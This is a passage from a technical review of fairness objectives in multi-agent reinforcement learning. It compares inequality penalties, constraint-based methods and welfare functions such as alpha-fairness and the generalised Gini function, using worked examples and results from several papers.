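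A and B tie when 12 − 3.56w = 10 − 0.47w, which gives a weight of about 0.65. B and C tie when 10 − 0.47w = 6, which gives a weight of about 8.5. Between those weights, the penalty replaces a lopsided outcome with a nearly even one, which is probably what the designer wanted. Above 8.5, it causes levelling down by selecting C, although every agent gets more in B.

The safe range for w is narrower than these three outcomes suggest. If the first agent in B discards one unit of its return, the outcome becomes (3, 3, 3). This scores 9 at any weight, so it scores higher than B once w exceeds 1/0.47 ≈ 2.12. With n agents, a gain by one agent never lowers this reward if w is at most n/√(n − 1), which is about 2.12 for three agents and 3.33 for ten. Above this limit, the best-off agent can in some outcomes raise everyone's reward by wasting part of its own return.

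Moral philosophers use cases like C against strict egalitarianism, which measures justice by equality alone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a boat on which equality would mean throwing nobody overboard and letting all the passengers die. The paper argues that methods for making machine-learning systems fair between groups are strictly egalitarian by default and so cause avoidable harm. An egalitarian can reply that levelling down is better in one respect, equality, but still worse overall. The designer must then decide how much equality is worth, which in this reward means choosing w.

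A penalty on spread also gives no priority to the agents with the lowest returns. Suppose four agents have returns of 1, 3, 20 and 22. Moving one unit from the second agent to the first gives (2, 2, 20, 22), and moving one from the fourth to the third gives (1, 3, 21, 21). Both transfers leave the total unchanged and reduce the standard deviation by the same amount, so they raise the reward equally, although only the first helps the poorest agent. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, make the same objection to equality measures in general, which can improve as much from a rearrangement among millionaires as from one that helps the very poor.

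### Why the weight has no meaning by itself

The weight converts units of spread into units of total return, so its effect depends on how the designer measures both. The next table gives the two thresholds for different pairs of terms, with returns measured first in dollars and then in cents.

| Reward | A gives way to B | B gives way to C | Same thresholds in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total − w × standard deviation | 0.65 | 8.5 | 0.65 and 8.5 |
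| Mean − w × standard deviation | 0.22 | 2.8 | 0.22 and 2.8 |
| Total − w × variance | 0.16 | 18 | 0.0016 and 0.18 |
| Total − w × Gini index | 5.3 | 60 | 530 and 6,000 |

A weight of 1 therefore selects B in the first three rows and A in the fourth. With returns in cents, it selects C in the third row, even though the agents and their environment are the same. This mismatch of scale can affect any reward that adds several terms, including the four-part land-use reward discussed later.

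Chen and Hooker point out that the weight is especially hard to interpret when the fairness measure has different units from the returns, as the Gini index does. Multiplying the two terms avoids an explicit weight. They discuss an objective that multiplies the total by 1 minus the Gini index, which simplifies to

Σᵢ Rᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ<ⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

This gives 6.67 for A, 9.33 for B and 6 for C, so B scores highest in any currency. But the formula is still a total minus a penalty, with the weight now fixed at 1/n. Chen and Hooker ask why that balance should suit every application.

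### Multiplying efficiency by fairness

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, also used multiplication, in an early design that researchers still use for comparison. Each agent has its own "fair-efficient" reward:

r̂ᵢ = (ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

Here uᵢ is the agent's average reward per step so far, ū is the mean of these averages across the group, and c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step. The numerator rises with the group's performance. The denominator grows as the agent's average moves away from the mean in either direction, so an agent that is ahead has a reason to hold back. The constant ε, set to 0.1 in the experiments, prevents division by zero.

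Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies under this reward share the resource equally and waste none of it. The proof assumes that agents can divide the resource in any proportion over an unlimited time. Without that assumption, the reward can still cause levelling down. Suppose A, B and C are average rewards per step, with c = 10. In B, the first agent is 20% above the mean of 3.33 and the others are 10% below it, so their fair-efficient rewards are 1.11, 1.67 and 1.67. In C, nobody deviates from the mean and each agent receives 0.2/0.1 = 2, so all three get a higher training reward than in B. If they could share B's total equally, each would receive 3.33, which is more than in C.

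This reward was also hard to learn with a single policy, because the right action depends on whether the agent is ahead or behind. Jiang and Lu therefore gave each agent a controller that chooses among four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy maximises the agent's own reward from the environment. The others learn varied behaviour that the controller can tell apart, such as staying in different corners away from the resources. After training, the controller tended to choose the first sub-policy when the agent was below average and one of the others when it was above.

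The first test was a job-scheduling game in which four agents share one server on a small grid. Only one agent can occupy the server at a time, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays there.

| Training reward | Server in use | Coefficient of variation | Lowest agent's share of time | Highest agent's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Group average | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
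| Lowest agent's return | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fair-efficient, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Fair-efficient, with controller | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The controller accounts for much of the gain in efficiency. Adding it to agents trained on the lowest agent's return raised server use from 47% to 62%, but they still did worse than agents with the full fair-efficient design.

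In the second game, ten Pac-Man-like agents chase three targets, and each capture makes an agent larger and faster. Self-interested agents captured 791 targets in total, but one agent took about 200 and another only one. With the fair-efficient reward and the controller, the agents captured 830, and each took between 79 and 94. Fairness raised the total here because it kept all ten agents capable of hunting. With the same reward but no controller, the coefficient of variation was still 0.06, but the agents captured only 251 targets.

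The third game was a factory in which each product needs one part from each of five agents. Here too, an even spread is useful because surplus parts from one agent are wasted. The full method made 48 products, compared with 19 for self-interested agents. The version without the controller was more equal than the self-interested agents but made only 15 products. Its most productive agent made 24 parts instead of 58, and its least productive made 15 instead of 19.

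### Putting a floor under the total

A reward can instead contain an explicit guard against equal but poor results. Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-MARL*, trained six relief centres to distribute perishable supplies after a disaster. Each day, every centre divides its stock between local people, a reserve and shipments to the other five. All the centres receive the same reward:

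R = w₁ q_min − w₂ E − w₃ max(0, φ − Q)

The worst-served centre meets a fraction q_min of its local demand. E is the average distance between each centre's fraction and the mean, and Q is the fraction of demand met across the whole network. The last term subtracts a penalty when Q falls below a floor φ. Chowdhury and colleagues added it to stop the centres from achieving equity by serving everyone equally badly. They set w₃ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₁. All three terms are measured in fractions of demand, so their weights are easier to compare than weights on dollars and a Gini index.

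The floor can change how the same formula ranks B and C. The minimum is 3 in B and 2 in C, and the average distance from the mean is 0.44 in B and 0 in C. Without the floor, B scores 3w₁ − 0.44w₂ and C scores 2w₁, so C wins when w₂ is more than 2.25 times w₁. A floor of 9 on the total lowers C's score by 3w₃ and leaves B's unchanged. Since w₃ is at least as large as w₂, B then always wins. A floor of 6 would make no difference, because C already meets it.

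At the start of training, the service gap E was small because every centre served its area poorly. The floor is meant to address this problem of a small gap produced by poor service everywhere. As the agents learned, the gap widened to 0.213 and then narrowed while service continued to improve.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the trained policies on 20 new simulated disruptions and on a simulation of Hurricane Ian in six Florida counties. The hurricane test used real records of power cuts and requests for assistance, but its demand and supply figures were based on assumptions. They compared the policies with simple rules, such as serving local people first and dividing any surplus equally among the other centres.

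| Method | Total service, new disruptions | Worst centre | Gap | Total service, Hurricane Ian | Worst centre | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.726 | 0.276 | 0.245 |
| Equal division of surplus | 0.698 | 0.342 | 0.213 | 0.749 | 0.419 | 0.177 |
| Learned policy | 0.628 | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.686 | 0.454 | 0.126 |

The learned policy had the smallest gap and served the worst centre best, but it met less of the total demand than centres that shared nothing. It shipped about 21% of demand in both tests, roughly twice as much as the equal-division rule. Shipments take one to four days and lose some stock on the way, which may explain part of the shortfall. The policy's advantage over equal division for the worst centre was statistically significant in the hurricane test, but on the new disruptions it was only 4.2% and not significant.

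The gain for the worst-served places also reduced service elsewhere. In Charlotte, the most affected county, the learned policy raised service from 0.348 without sharing to 0.551. In Lee, which had a surplus, service fell from 0.918 to 0.766, compared with 0.860 under the sharing rules. The floor protects the network's total but not individual donors, so Chowdhury and colleagues recommend explicit limits on how far a donor's service may fall.

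The gap can still be misleading on its own. Agents trained on the same reward, but without a critic with access to the whole network's records, had a gap of 0.180 on the new disruptions, almost the same as the main method, but they met only 0.560 of the total demand and 0.277 of the demand at the worst centre.

### Penalising gaps between groups

Sometimes the designer cares about a particular group more than about the spread across all agents. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, divide agents by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic that should not affect what they can expect to earn. Their method, Fair-PPO, adds a penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The main version of the penalty is

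L = α |Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + β |V̄₁ − V̄₀|

The first part of the penalty compares the two groups' average returns in the last episode. The second compares their average future returns, as predicted by the agents' value estimates from the current state. If the groups averaged 6 and 10 in the last episode and their predicted averages are 5 and 6, weights of α = 0.5 on the first part and β = 0.25 on the second give a penalty of 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25. The penalty includes predicted returns because past returns alone can be a poor guide early in training or when outcomes are very random.

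This penalty targets demographic parity, which means equal average returns for the two groups. It ignores differences within each group, so returns of (9, 1) in one and (5, 5) in the other incur no penalty because both average 5. La Malfa and colleagues also tested conditional statistical parity, which compares the groups separately within legitimate categories, such as patients with the same medical priority. A third version, counterfactual fairness, compares an agent's return with what it would receive if its sensitive attribute were reversed.

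One test environment was Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which some agents prefer red berries and others prefer blue. Agents plant and ripen bushes of their preferred colour and can obstruct their opponents. Half the agents on each side can move only every second turn, and this impairment is the sensitive attribute. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper, with the same title, that Fair-PPO reduced the gap between impaired and unimpaired agents by up to 50–60% compared with PPO.

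The fairest policy under the demographic parity penalty reduced unimpaired agents' rewards by 56% and impaired agents' rewards by 53%. Across the four fairest policies, the losses ranged from 44% to 56%. La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a comparable sacrifice by both groups. Judged by group averages, however, it is levelling down, because the impaired agents, whom the penalty was meant to help, lost about half their rewards. If everyone's reward halves, the absolute gap also halves, but relative shares stay the same. Much of the measured improvement could therefore come from the smaller total reward.

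Larger penalty weights did not reliably produce fairer policies. The demographic gap shrank most with α = 0 and β = 0.25, and less with α = β = 1. For conditional parity, the best weights were α = 0.75 and β = 0.25.

The 2026 version adds a hospital simulation with 300 patients arriving a day. Three learning agents choose wards, assign escorts and move doctors between departments. Here the penalty is for inequality between patients who need help moving and those who don't.

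| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| Jiang and Lu's method | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO, which uses a welfare function | 240.0 | 9.10 |

One setting made the gap between the groups slightly larger than with no penalty, and another reduced it a little with almost no drop in the number of patients treated. The fairest setting in the table reduced the gap by 22%, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. Judging the policies only by the gap would therefore mean choosing the one that treated the fewest people. SOTO treated more than three times as many patients as the fairest setting, but with a larger gap.

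In the berry game, Jiang and Lu's method produced the smallest gap between groups but much lower rewards and a worse Gini index than the other methods. Its agents ate berries until they exhausted the supply. By contrast, the Fair-PPO policies with the smallest gaps spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps other agents. La Malfa and colleagues found that these policies reduced average rewards without worsening the Gini index.

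### Choosing a target instead of a weight

A designer who doesn't know what w should be may still know how much inequality is acceptable. The agents can then maximise the team reward subject to that limit. A minimum Jain index of 0.85, for example, rules out A (0.56) but allows B (0.98) and C (1). The agents would then choose B because it has a higher total than C. But a strict limit can also cause levelling down. A minimum of 0.99 would rule out B and leave only C.

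*AdaFair-MARL* enforces such a limit with a primal-dual rule, which alternates between two steps. The agents first improve their policies using the team reward minus λ times the amount by which they miss the target. The training program then raises λ if they still miss the target, or lowers it if they do better than required. The multiplier λ has the same role as w, but the program adjusts it during training.

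The test was a simulated resuscitation, in which three agents with different skills fetch equipment, compress the patient's chest and give rescue breaths in a fixed order. The Jain index measures how evenly the agents divide the completed tasks.

| Method | Task success | Jain index of workload | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 10 |
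| Fixed weight of 30 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 30 |
| Target of 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| Target of 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 7.4 |
| Target of 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 20 |

Without a penalty, one agent did nearly all the work, and the index was close to 1/3, the lowest possible value for three agents. Fixed penalties changed this only a little, but a target of 0.85 produced an almost even split with similar task success.

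*AdaFair-MARL* reports that 99% of test episodes met the target of 0.75, but that is impossible with an average of 0.67 if both figures use the same index. It is also unclear why a multiplier of 20 worked so much better than a fixed weight of 30. The target is a constant, so at a fixed λ the agents have the same incentives as under an ordinary penalty on the Jain index. Either the gradual adjustment mattered a great deal or the two penalties used different scales. For the strictest target, λ also reached its upper limit of 20, so the program could not have raised it further.

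### Identifying the disadvantaged agents

Setting a target for a single measure of inequality does not identify who is worse off. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* that measures such as the Gini and Jain indices hide both which agents are treated unequally and how far each one is from an acceptable outcome. For example, returns of (8, 4, 4, 4) and (6, 6, 6, 2) both total 20 and have the same standard deviation, Gini index and Jain index, even though one agent is far ahead of three equals in the first case and far behind them in the second.

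Their reply is to give each agent a tolerance band around the group's mean, x̄. An agent's excess is the distance by which its outcome falls outside the band:

eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄)

With τ = 0.25, agents may be up to 25% above or below the mean. The mean in A is 4, so the band runs from 3 to 5 and the excesses are 4, 1 and 2. All the agents in B and C are inside their bands, so they have no excess. The rule does not reward reducing inequality further within the band, so B wins because its total return is higher.

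Nguyen and colleagues combine the excesses into the Minimum Reallocation of Excess, or MRE:

H = ½ Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē|

where ē is the average excess. For A, H is 1.67. A primal-dual rule then raises a multiplier when H, divided by the number of agents, exceeds a chosen budget, and lowers it when H is within the budget. In decentralised training, the penalty falls on the agents outside the band, in proportion to their own excess.

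The per-agent excesses show which agents are outside the band. In (8, 4, 4, 4), only the first agent is outside it, and in (6, 6, 6, 2), only the last. The combined measure, H, is 1.31 in both cases, so, like the Gini index, it doesn't distinguish them. The excesses also don't show whether an agent has too much or too little.

A more serious flaw is that the combined measure is zero whenever all the excesses are equal, even if they are large. For returns of (10, 10, 0, 0), every agent is 5 away from the mean and has an excess of 3.75, so H = 0. Moving one unit from a rich agent to a poor one gives (10, 9, 1, 0), which is more equal, but H rises to 1. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' statement that equalising transfers never increase the measure. They do suggest measuring excess above and below the mean separately, which would fix this case. For the two agents below the mean, the measure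 falls from 3.75 to 3.25 after the transfer.

They tested the rule by adding it to existing methods. One test used the job-scheduling game with four agents and one server. The methods in the table are COMA (the critic-based method described earlier), Jiang and Lu's method, and WQMIX (a form of value decomposition). If the agents used the server fully and shared it equally, each would get 0.25.

| Method | Server in use | Lowest share | Highest share | Coefficient of variation | MRE |
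|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 17.58 |
| COMA with the rule | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 10.46 |
| Jiang and Lu's method | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 10.90 |
| Jiang and Lu's method with the rule | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 7.43 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with the rule | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 9.08 |

For the first two methods, the rule reduced inequality with little change in the server's use, but the highest share was still at least ten times the lowest. Without the rule, WQMIX looked very fair because its agents left the server idle about two thirds of the time. With the rule, they used it more than twice as much, but inequality rose sharply and the lowest share halved, which a constraint on inequality does not explain.

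The results for Jiang and Lu's method also differ greatly from the original ones, with a coefficient of variation of 1.04 here against 0.17 in their paper, and a lowest share of 0.03 against 0.18. The two papers' coefficients for self-interested agents were almost identical, at 1.57 and 1.56, so the difference probably lies in how each team implemented or trained the method.

In the Pac-Man-like game, adding the rule also lowered MRE and raised the worst-off agent's outcome while keeping totals similar. Nguyen and colleagues then varied the multiplier's upper limit from 2 to 20. Low limits left MRE high because the penalty could not grow enough to change the agents' behaviour. Raising the limit above about 12 to 15 brought little further improvement, and the total score was about the same at all but the lowest limits.

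## Do rewards built on a welfare function avoid those failures?

A designer can replace the inequality penalty with a welfare function that gives more weight to agents that have less. With a well-chosen function, a gain for one agent always raises the score if nobody else loses, so the best outcome never involves levelling down. An inequality penalty with a high weight doesn't guarantee this. But welfare functions have weaknesses too. Some depend on where the reward scale has its zero, others depend on the units of each agent's return, and most are harder to learn than a plain total.

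### Three requirements

In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021) ask for three properties in a fair welfare function. Efficiency, in the economic sense, means that an outcome scores higher than any outcome it Pareto-dominates. It does not require the highest total. Impartiality means that the score depends on the returns and not on who gets them, so (9, 2, 1) and (1, 9, 2) score the same. Equity is the Pigou-Dalton principle, which says that a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as it is smaller than the gap between them.

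The plain sum is efficient and impartial, but transfers between agents don't change it. Subtracting w times the standard deviation makes the objective rise when a transfer reduces inequality. If w is large, however, the objective fails efficiency, and C = (2, 2, 2) can score higher than B = (4, 3, 3).

### The alpha-fair family

Network engineers developed alpha-fairness to divide bandwidth among users. It has a single parameter, α, which sets how strongly the score favours those with less:

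W = Σᵢ Rᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≠ 1, and W = Σᵢ ln Rᵢ for α = 1

With α = 0, W is the sum of returns. With α = 1, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the returns, or Nash welfare. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin, which judges an outcome by its lowest return. The table applies the formula to the three running examples, including A = (9, 2, 1). Scores are comparable only within a row.

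| α | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 12 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 0.5 | 10.83 | 10.93 | 8.49 | B |
| 1 (logarithms) | 2.89 | 3.58 | 2.08 | B |
| 2 | −1.61 | −0.92 | −1.50 | B |
| Limit (minimum) | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |

A and B tie at α ≈ 0.46, and B is best at any higher α. C never beats B, because every agent has more in B and each term of the formula rises with the agent's return. Wasting one unit to turn B into (3, 3, 3) also lowers the score at every finite α.

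Nash welfare is the easiest member of the family to interpret, because doubling any agent's return doubles the score. Going from B to A multiplies the first agent's return by 2.25, the second's by 2/3 and the third's by 1/3, so the product halves from 36 to 18. The family also gives priority to the agents with the lowest returns, which the standard deviation does not. With returns of 1, 3, 20 and 22, moving one unit from the second agent to the first raises the product by a third, while moving one unit from the fourth to the third raises it by about 0.2%.

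A high α can still favour an outcome with a much lower total. When α is above about 1.74, C scores higher than A, although A has twice the total. The first agent gets 7 less in C than in A, but the third gets 1 more, so choosing C is not levelling down.

### The generalised Gini function

The other main family sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives each rank a fixed weight:

G = w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + wₙR₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

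Here R₍₁₎ is the lowest return. In their experiments, Zimmer and colleagues halve the weight at each rank. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, A scores 2.13, B scores 2.75 and C scores 1.75. Equal weights give the plain sum, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 give maximin. If each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, B scores higher than A when that fraction is below about 0.74.

This family explains why some inequality penalties are safe and others are not. The total multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index, which Chen and Hooker discuss, is a generalised Gini function. For three agents, its weights from worst-off to best-off are 5/3, 1 and 1/3. All are positive, so B scores higher than C. Doubling the penalty changes the weights to 7/3, 1 and −1/3. The best-off agent now has a negative weight, so throwing away its gains raises the score.

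### How agents learn a welfare objective

A learner needs to know how much each action helps. Its advantage estimate compares the return it expects after an action with the return it expects on average from the same state. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the agents' advantages as follows:

A_F = Σⱼ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α

Aⱼ is agent j's advantage, Vⱼ is its expected return from the start of the episode, and ν is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The formula follows from the slope of the alpha-fair function, which is 1/R^α. An extra unit of return therefore counts for less when it goes to an agent whose expected return is already high.

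Suppose the agents expect returns of 9, 2 and 1, and an action would raise the first agent's return by 3 and lower the third's by 0.5. The plain total would rise by 2.5. With α = 1 and ν small enough to ignore, the weighted result is 3/9 − 0.5/1 = −0.17, so training makes the action less likely, but with α = 0.5 it is 3/3 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, so training makes it more likely. The weights in the generalised Gini function depend only on the agents' ranks.

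Zimmer and colleagues found that training agents directly on this signal did not work well, which they attribute to the credit assignment problem. They therefore gave each agent two networks, in a design called SOTO. The self-oriented network learns to raise the agent's own return. The team-oriented network learns to raise welfare, and its inputs include the self-oriented network's suggested action and the neighbours' estimated returns, so an agent that has less than its neighbours can follow that suggestion. Agents always use the self-oriented network at the start of training, and the probability of using it falls steadily to zero by the halfway point.

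In Jiang and Lu's Pac-Man-like game, SOTO had a higher total, a higher minimum and less spread than agents that used an ordinary network with the same welfare objective. It also had a higher total and minimum than Jiang and Lu's method, although SOTO's alpha-fair version had a higher coefficient of variation. Performance fell when Zimmer and colleagues replaced the trained selfish network with a random one, so the benefit did not come just from a larger network.

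Their second test had nine traffic lights on a three-by-three grid. Each light's reward was minus the waiting time at its own junction. Self-interested lights did worse overall than a well-tuned fixed timetable, while SOTO had the lowest waiting times. Jiang and Lu's method had the familiar problem of equal but poor results, since it spread the waiting more evenly than random lights did but had the longest total wait.

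Zimmer and colleagues also prove that training approaches the best possible welfare, to within an error that depends on how well the agents estimate their returns and advantages. The proof assumes that each return is a concave function of the policy's parameters, so it has no local peaks lower than its highest point. This assumption generally does not hold for deep networks.

A later method, FAPPO, removes the two-part network. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) train each agent separately to maximise a generalised Gini function. In a second version, the agents exchange messages through an attention mechanism that learns which ones matter. They tested the method on a small grid with three agents and random movement, and on a version of the Pac-Man-like game with ten agents. They report that both versions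 beat SOTO and Jiang and Lu's method on total return and on spread.

The evidence is thin because the paper is a short abstract that gives its results only as bar charts. It also uses the team reward to approximate each agent's own reward. If every agent therefore learns from the same number, the welfare function has no differences between agents' rewards to adjust for, and it is unclear where the extra equity comes from.

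### Altruism on logarithmic payoffs

A welfare function can also be one part of an agent's reward. In Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, each agent adds a share of the others' logarithmic payoffs to its own:

uᵢ = ln pᵢ + a Σⱼ≠ᵢ ln pⱼ

Here pᵢ is agent i's original payoff and a is the altruism weight. The agent is selfish when a = 0 and maximises Nash welfare when a = 1.

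In the running prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each agent 3, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth (1 + a) ln 3 and defecting is worth ln 4 + a ln 1 = ln 4. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when a is at least

(ln 4 − ln 3) / (ln 3 − ln 1) ≈ 0.26

With plain payoffs, the condition is 3 + 3a ≥ 4 + a, which gives a threshold of 0.5. That corresponds to the self-interest level of 2/3 found earlier.

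The weight of 0.5 applies to units of payoff, while 0.26 applies to proportional changes, so the lower number does not mean that the agents need only half as much altruism. A defector raises its own payoff by a third and cuts the other agent's by two thirds, and the logarithm already magnifies the victim's loss relative to the defector's gain before any altruism is added.

Logarithms also make it harder to escape from mutual defection. An agent that starts cooperating alone cuts its own payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the other's from 2 to 4. These changes are equal and opposite in logarithms, so switching raises the agent's reward only if the weight a is above 1. When a is between 0.26 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. With plain payoffs, any a above 0.5 makes cooperation better whatever the other agent does. The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers only whether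 cooperation can last once established.

They then tested the idea in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps. Agents that started near the apples had an advantage. One group's shared objective was the total return, and the other's was the Nash welfare of returns. The first group picked about 40 apples per episode. Two agents picked nearly all of them, and the Gini index was near 0.8. The second group picked about 120, split roughly evenly among all seven agents.

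The agents in the first group would have scored three times as high on their own objective with the second group's policies, but they failed to learn those policies. The result therefore does not show that Nash welfare is a better way to get a high total in general. Xu and colleagues suggest that the credit assignment problem caused the failure, and that dividing by expected returns weakens the distracting signal from other agents' rewards.

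The results for different altruism weights fit this explanation. The group with a = 0.7 picked the most apples, while a = 0.2 left agents too selfish to coordinate the cleaning. The fully altruistic group (a = 1) had the lowest total and the worst Gini index, though the index stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 for every weight. There is no proof that training converges with this method.

### A method with guarantees

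The alpha-fair method from Xu and colleagues' June 2026 paper is meant to fill that gap. It builds on trust-region learning, which limits how far a policy can move in one update. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made.

For the exact version of this procedure, they prove that an update never lowers welfare, that welfare converges, and that the policies can settle only at Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium can still have poor welfare if improving it requires two agents to change their policies together, as in the earlier example of two players stuck at an expensive facility.

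The exact procedure is also impractical because its penalty for changing a policy can be large enough to make each step tiny. For two agents with α = 1, ν = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, the penalty's coefficient is about 8.8 million. The practical versions instead limit the step size directly and estimate the advantages from samples, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

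In Commons Harvest, the alpha-fair versions picked slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the total, and had a lower Gini index. In Clean Up, a higher α also gave more equal results, but the gain in apples was minimal, and the group's February method seemed to do better than the new ones. Much of the threefold advantage in the February experiment therefore probably came from a weak comparison. The plots show variation within a stretch of training but not between independent runs, so the small differences are hard to judge.

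Training was least stable with α = 1.5, because this value gives far more weight to agents with low expected returns. If ν = 0.1 and one agent expects a return of 0 while another expects 10, the first agent's advantage counts about 10 times as much as the second's when α = 0.5, 101 times as much when α = 1, and over 1,000 times as much when α = 1.5. The whole group then learns mainly from its worst learner, whose estimates may be unreliable. In Clean Up, one of the algorithms needed a step limit at α = 1.5 that was one-tenth of the limit used at the lower values.

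### The zero point and the units

Nash welfare, like the Gini index, depends on the zero point. If every return rises by 10, A becomes (19, 12, 11) and B becomes (14, 13, 13), with products of 2,508 and 2,366. Nash welfare is now higher for A because the gaps between the agents, though unchanged, are smaller relative to the returns. The α above which B ranks above A rises from 0.46 to about 1.72.

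Maximin has the opposite weakness. Changing one agent's unit can change its ranking, but adding the same amount to every return cannot. If a designer records the first agent's return in a unit ten times as large, A becomes (0.9, 2, 1) and B becomes (0.4, 3, 3). The first agent now has the lowest recorded return in both, and maximin switches from B to A. The next table gives the preferred outcome under each change.

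| Change to the returns | Sum | Nash welfare | Generalised Gini (1/2, 1/4, 1/8) | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B | B |
| Add 10 to every return | A | A | B | B |
| Divide the first agent's return by 10 | B | B | B | A |

The change of unit does not affect Nash welfare's ranking, because dividing one agent's return by 10 divides every product by 10. The drawback is that the earlier adjustment for agents of different ability, dividing each agent's return by its capacity, does not affect the ranking either. The first change does not affect the generalised Gini function, but a change of unit can. The Gini function kept B in the last row only because of the particular numbers.

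The usual reply to the zero-point problem is to choose a meaningful zero, such as what an agent would get if it took no part. Nash welfare then measures gains from taking part. The choice of zero affects the results, however. The general definition in Xu and colleagues' February paper subtracts the lowest possible payoff in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would leave the exploited cooperator with 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any altruism would make cooperation stable. Adding 10 to the payoffs instead raises the altruism threshold for stable cooperation from 0.26 to 0.44, while the threshold for plain payoffs stays at 0.5.

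Negative returns are a harder problem because they have no logarithm. Zimmer and colleagues could not apply alpha-fairness directly to the traffic lights, where all rewards were negative, so they used the generalised Gini function there. Xu and colleagues assume positive rewards throughout and acknowledge that this rules out many environments.

### What maximin leaves out

Maximin gives (3, 3, 4) and (3, 300, 400) the same score, although the second is better for two agents and worse for none, so it fails the strict form of efficiency. It also ranks any improvement for the worst-off agent, however small, above any gain for the others. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) observe in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that it often leads to inefficient results for this reason. In Jiang and Lu's scheduling game, for example, agents trained on the lowest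 return left the server idle more than half the time.

One repair is to give every agent other than the worst-off the same small positive weight. This restores efficiency, but (1, 1, 9) and (1, 5, 5) then get the same score because they have the same minimum and the same total, so inequality between the second and third agents is ignored. Another repair is leximin, which compares the lowest returns first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. The generalised Gini function approaches leximin when each weight is far larger than the next. When the weights decline more gently, it allows a large gain elsewhere to outweigh a tiny loss for the worst-off agent.

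### A fair chance or a fair result?

Suppose two agents can either toss a coin for a single prize worth 10 or take a sure 4 each. Under the coin toss, each agent's expected return is 5, so the Nash welfare of expected returns, which is their product, is 5 × 5 = 25, compared with 4 × 4 = 16 for the sure option. But the actual result of the toss is always (10, 0) or (0, 10), and both have a product of 0. Expected welfare, the average welfare of the actual results, is therefore 0 for the coin toss and 16 for the sure option. Maximizing expected welfare thus favors the sure option, while maximizing the Nash welfare of expected returns favors the coin toss.

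Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment. That claim is too strong. Expected returns are a good guide if the same agents toss the coin every day, because their totals will even out. But when the prize is a single organ for transplant, one patient goes without, and a designer may reasonably care about the actual result. In Grupen and colleagues' game, the pursuers with identical policies were treated fairly only in expected returns, since one of them could still collect everything in a given episode.

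The choice also affects whether random policies are worth considering. Siddique, Li and Cao show that, under the welfare of expected returns, a policy that acts at random can score higher than any deterministic one. Always giving the prize to the same agent has a welfare of 0, while choosing the winner at random has a welfare of 25. Under expected welfare, randomising cannot score higher than the best of the options it mixes.

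Zimmer and colleagues maximise the welfare of expected returns. Xu and colleagues calculate the welfare of expected returns separately for each starting position, then average the results. Luck during an episode can therefore cancel out, but an unfair starting position still lowers the agents' score.

### Why the reward no longer adds up

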